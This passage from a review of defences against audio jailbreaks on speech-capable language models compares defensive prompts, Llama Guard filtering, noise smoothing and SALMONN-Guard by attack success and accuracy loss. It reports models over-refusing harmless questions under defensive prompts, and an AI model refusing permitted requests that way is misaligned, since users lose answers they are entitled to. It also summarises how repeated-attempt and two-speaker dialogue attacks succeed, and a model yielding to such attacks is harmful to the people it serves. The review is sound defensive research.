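| Azure filter on answers | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| Llama Guard filter on answers | 35.7 | 40.2 |

The attack success rates are high partly because several attacks make many attempts and count as successful if one works.

All three prompts come from work on image models or text, and they differ in how much they direct the model's attention to the recording. JailbreakBench's prompt asks for responsible behaviour in general. FigStep's tells the model to check the audio for harmful instructions. AdaShield's tells it to examine the audio and judge it together with the user's instruction, much like the more specific reminder suggested earlier for the flatmates' recording. Attack success was highest with JailbreakBench's prompt and lowest with AdaShield's. Three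 prompts are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports mentioning the audio in the prompt and asking the model to judge it together with the instruction.

AdaShield's prompt also harmed normal answers the most. Peng and colleagues write that it lowers accuracy "by up to 6.3%", but 6.3 percentage points is the average loss, and some models lost far more. DiVA's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 9.7% and Qwen2-Audio's from 44.2% to 25.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only 1.3 points, while the success rate of attacks against it fell from 61.7% to 20.7%, so a stronger model may be able to follow such a prompt with little loss of accuracy.

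Some of the lost points may come from wrong answers rather than refusals. If refusals caused the entire average loss, AdaShield's prompt made the models refuse about 16% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Llama Guard reduced attack success almost as much as AdaShield's prompt and left accuracy practically unchanged, so Peng and colleagues recommend filtering answers. But general-knowledge questions are an easy test for such a filter because their answers contain nothing that could trigger it. Harmless questions about crime or medicine would be a better test of over-refusal.

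Peng and colleagues also gave Llama Guard a placeholder instead of the user's audio question because, they say, noise and other edits made some recordings impossible to transcribe accurately. But in a sample of 160 recordings with Feng and colleagues' own edits, Whisper's average word error rate was only 1.9%, so a filter that also uses the transcript may be more practical than Peng and colleagues suggest. Filtering dialogue attacks especially requires this extra context.

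Defences can also force an attacker to make more attempts. Peng and colleagues tested three attacks that involve repeated attempts and counted how many each success took. Llama Guard raised the number by 118.6% on average and JailbreakBench's prompt by 16.0%. The extra attempts give a service more time to detect a suspicious user, but this doesn't help against SACRED-Bench's dialogues, which need only one attempt.

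### The results side by side

The table below adds the main results for noise defences, self-reminders and SALMONN-Guard. The rows can't be ranked by final attack success rate because the models, attacks and judges differ, so it is safer to compare results within a row.

The over-refusal figures from Liao and colleagues come from synthesised XSTest questions with one speaker, but the attacks have two. In each pair of figures for SALMONN-Guard, the first is for the model Yang and colleagues built it from. In its row for overlapped speech, the last column gives false alarms on SACRED-Bench's harmless control set, where the models classified recordings instead of answering requests. The table has no column for abstention because none of the four studies reports it.

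| Defence | Study | Speakers in the attacks | Attack success, before → after (%) | Over-refusal, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper preprocessing | Liao and colleagues | Two, in turn | 42.45 → 3.17 | 36.8 → 38.2 |
| JailbreakBench's prompt | Liao and colleagues | Two, in turn | 42.45 → 33.94 | 36.8 → 48.8 |
| AEGIS | Liao and colleagues | Two, in turn | 42.45 → 0.00 | 36.8 → 42.1 |
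| SALMONN-Guard | Yang and colleagues | Two, in turn | 87.02 → 14.08 | Not measured |
| SALMONN-Guard | Yang and colleagues | Two at once | 99.78 → 12.93 | 1.25 → 0.00 (false alarms) |
| VoiceShield | Feng and colleagues | One | 24.5 → 16.5 | 17.1 → 30.7 |
| Defensive prompt | Feng and colleagues | One | 24.5 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 46.1 |
| AdaShield's prompt | Peng and colleagues | Mostly one | 53.7 → 34.1 | Not measured |
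| Llama Guard on answers | Peng and colleagues | Mostly one | 53.7 → 35.7 | Not measured |
| Self-reminder | Jin and colleagues | One | 41.6 → 25.3 | Not measured |
| Noise flooding | Qian and Li | One | 46.3 → 14.7 | Unknown → 8.4 |
| *SmoothGuard*, adapted to audio | Qian and Li | One | 46.3 → 9.5 | Unknown → 4.0 |
| Random smoothing of the input | Shamsaie and Modarressi | One per channel | 76.2 → 24.4 | Not reported |
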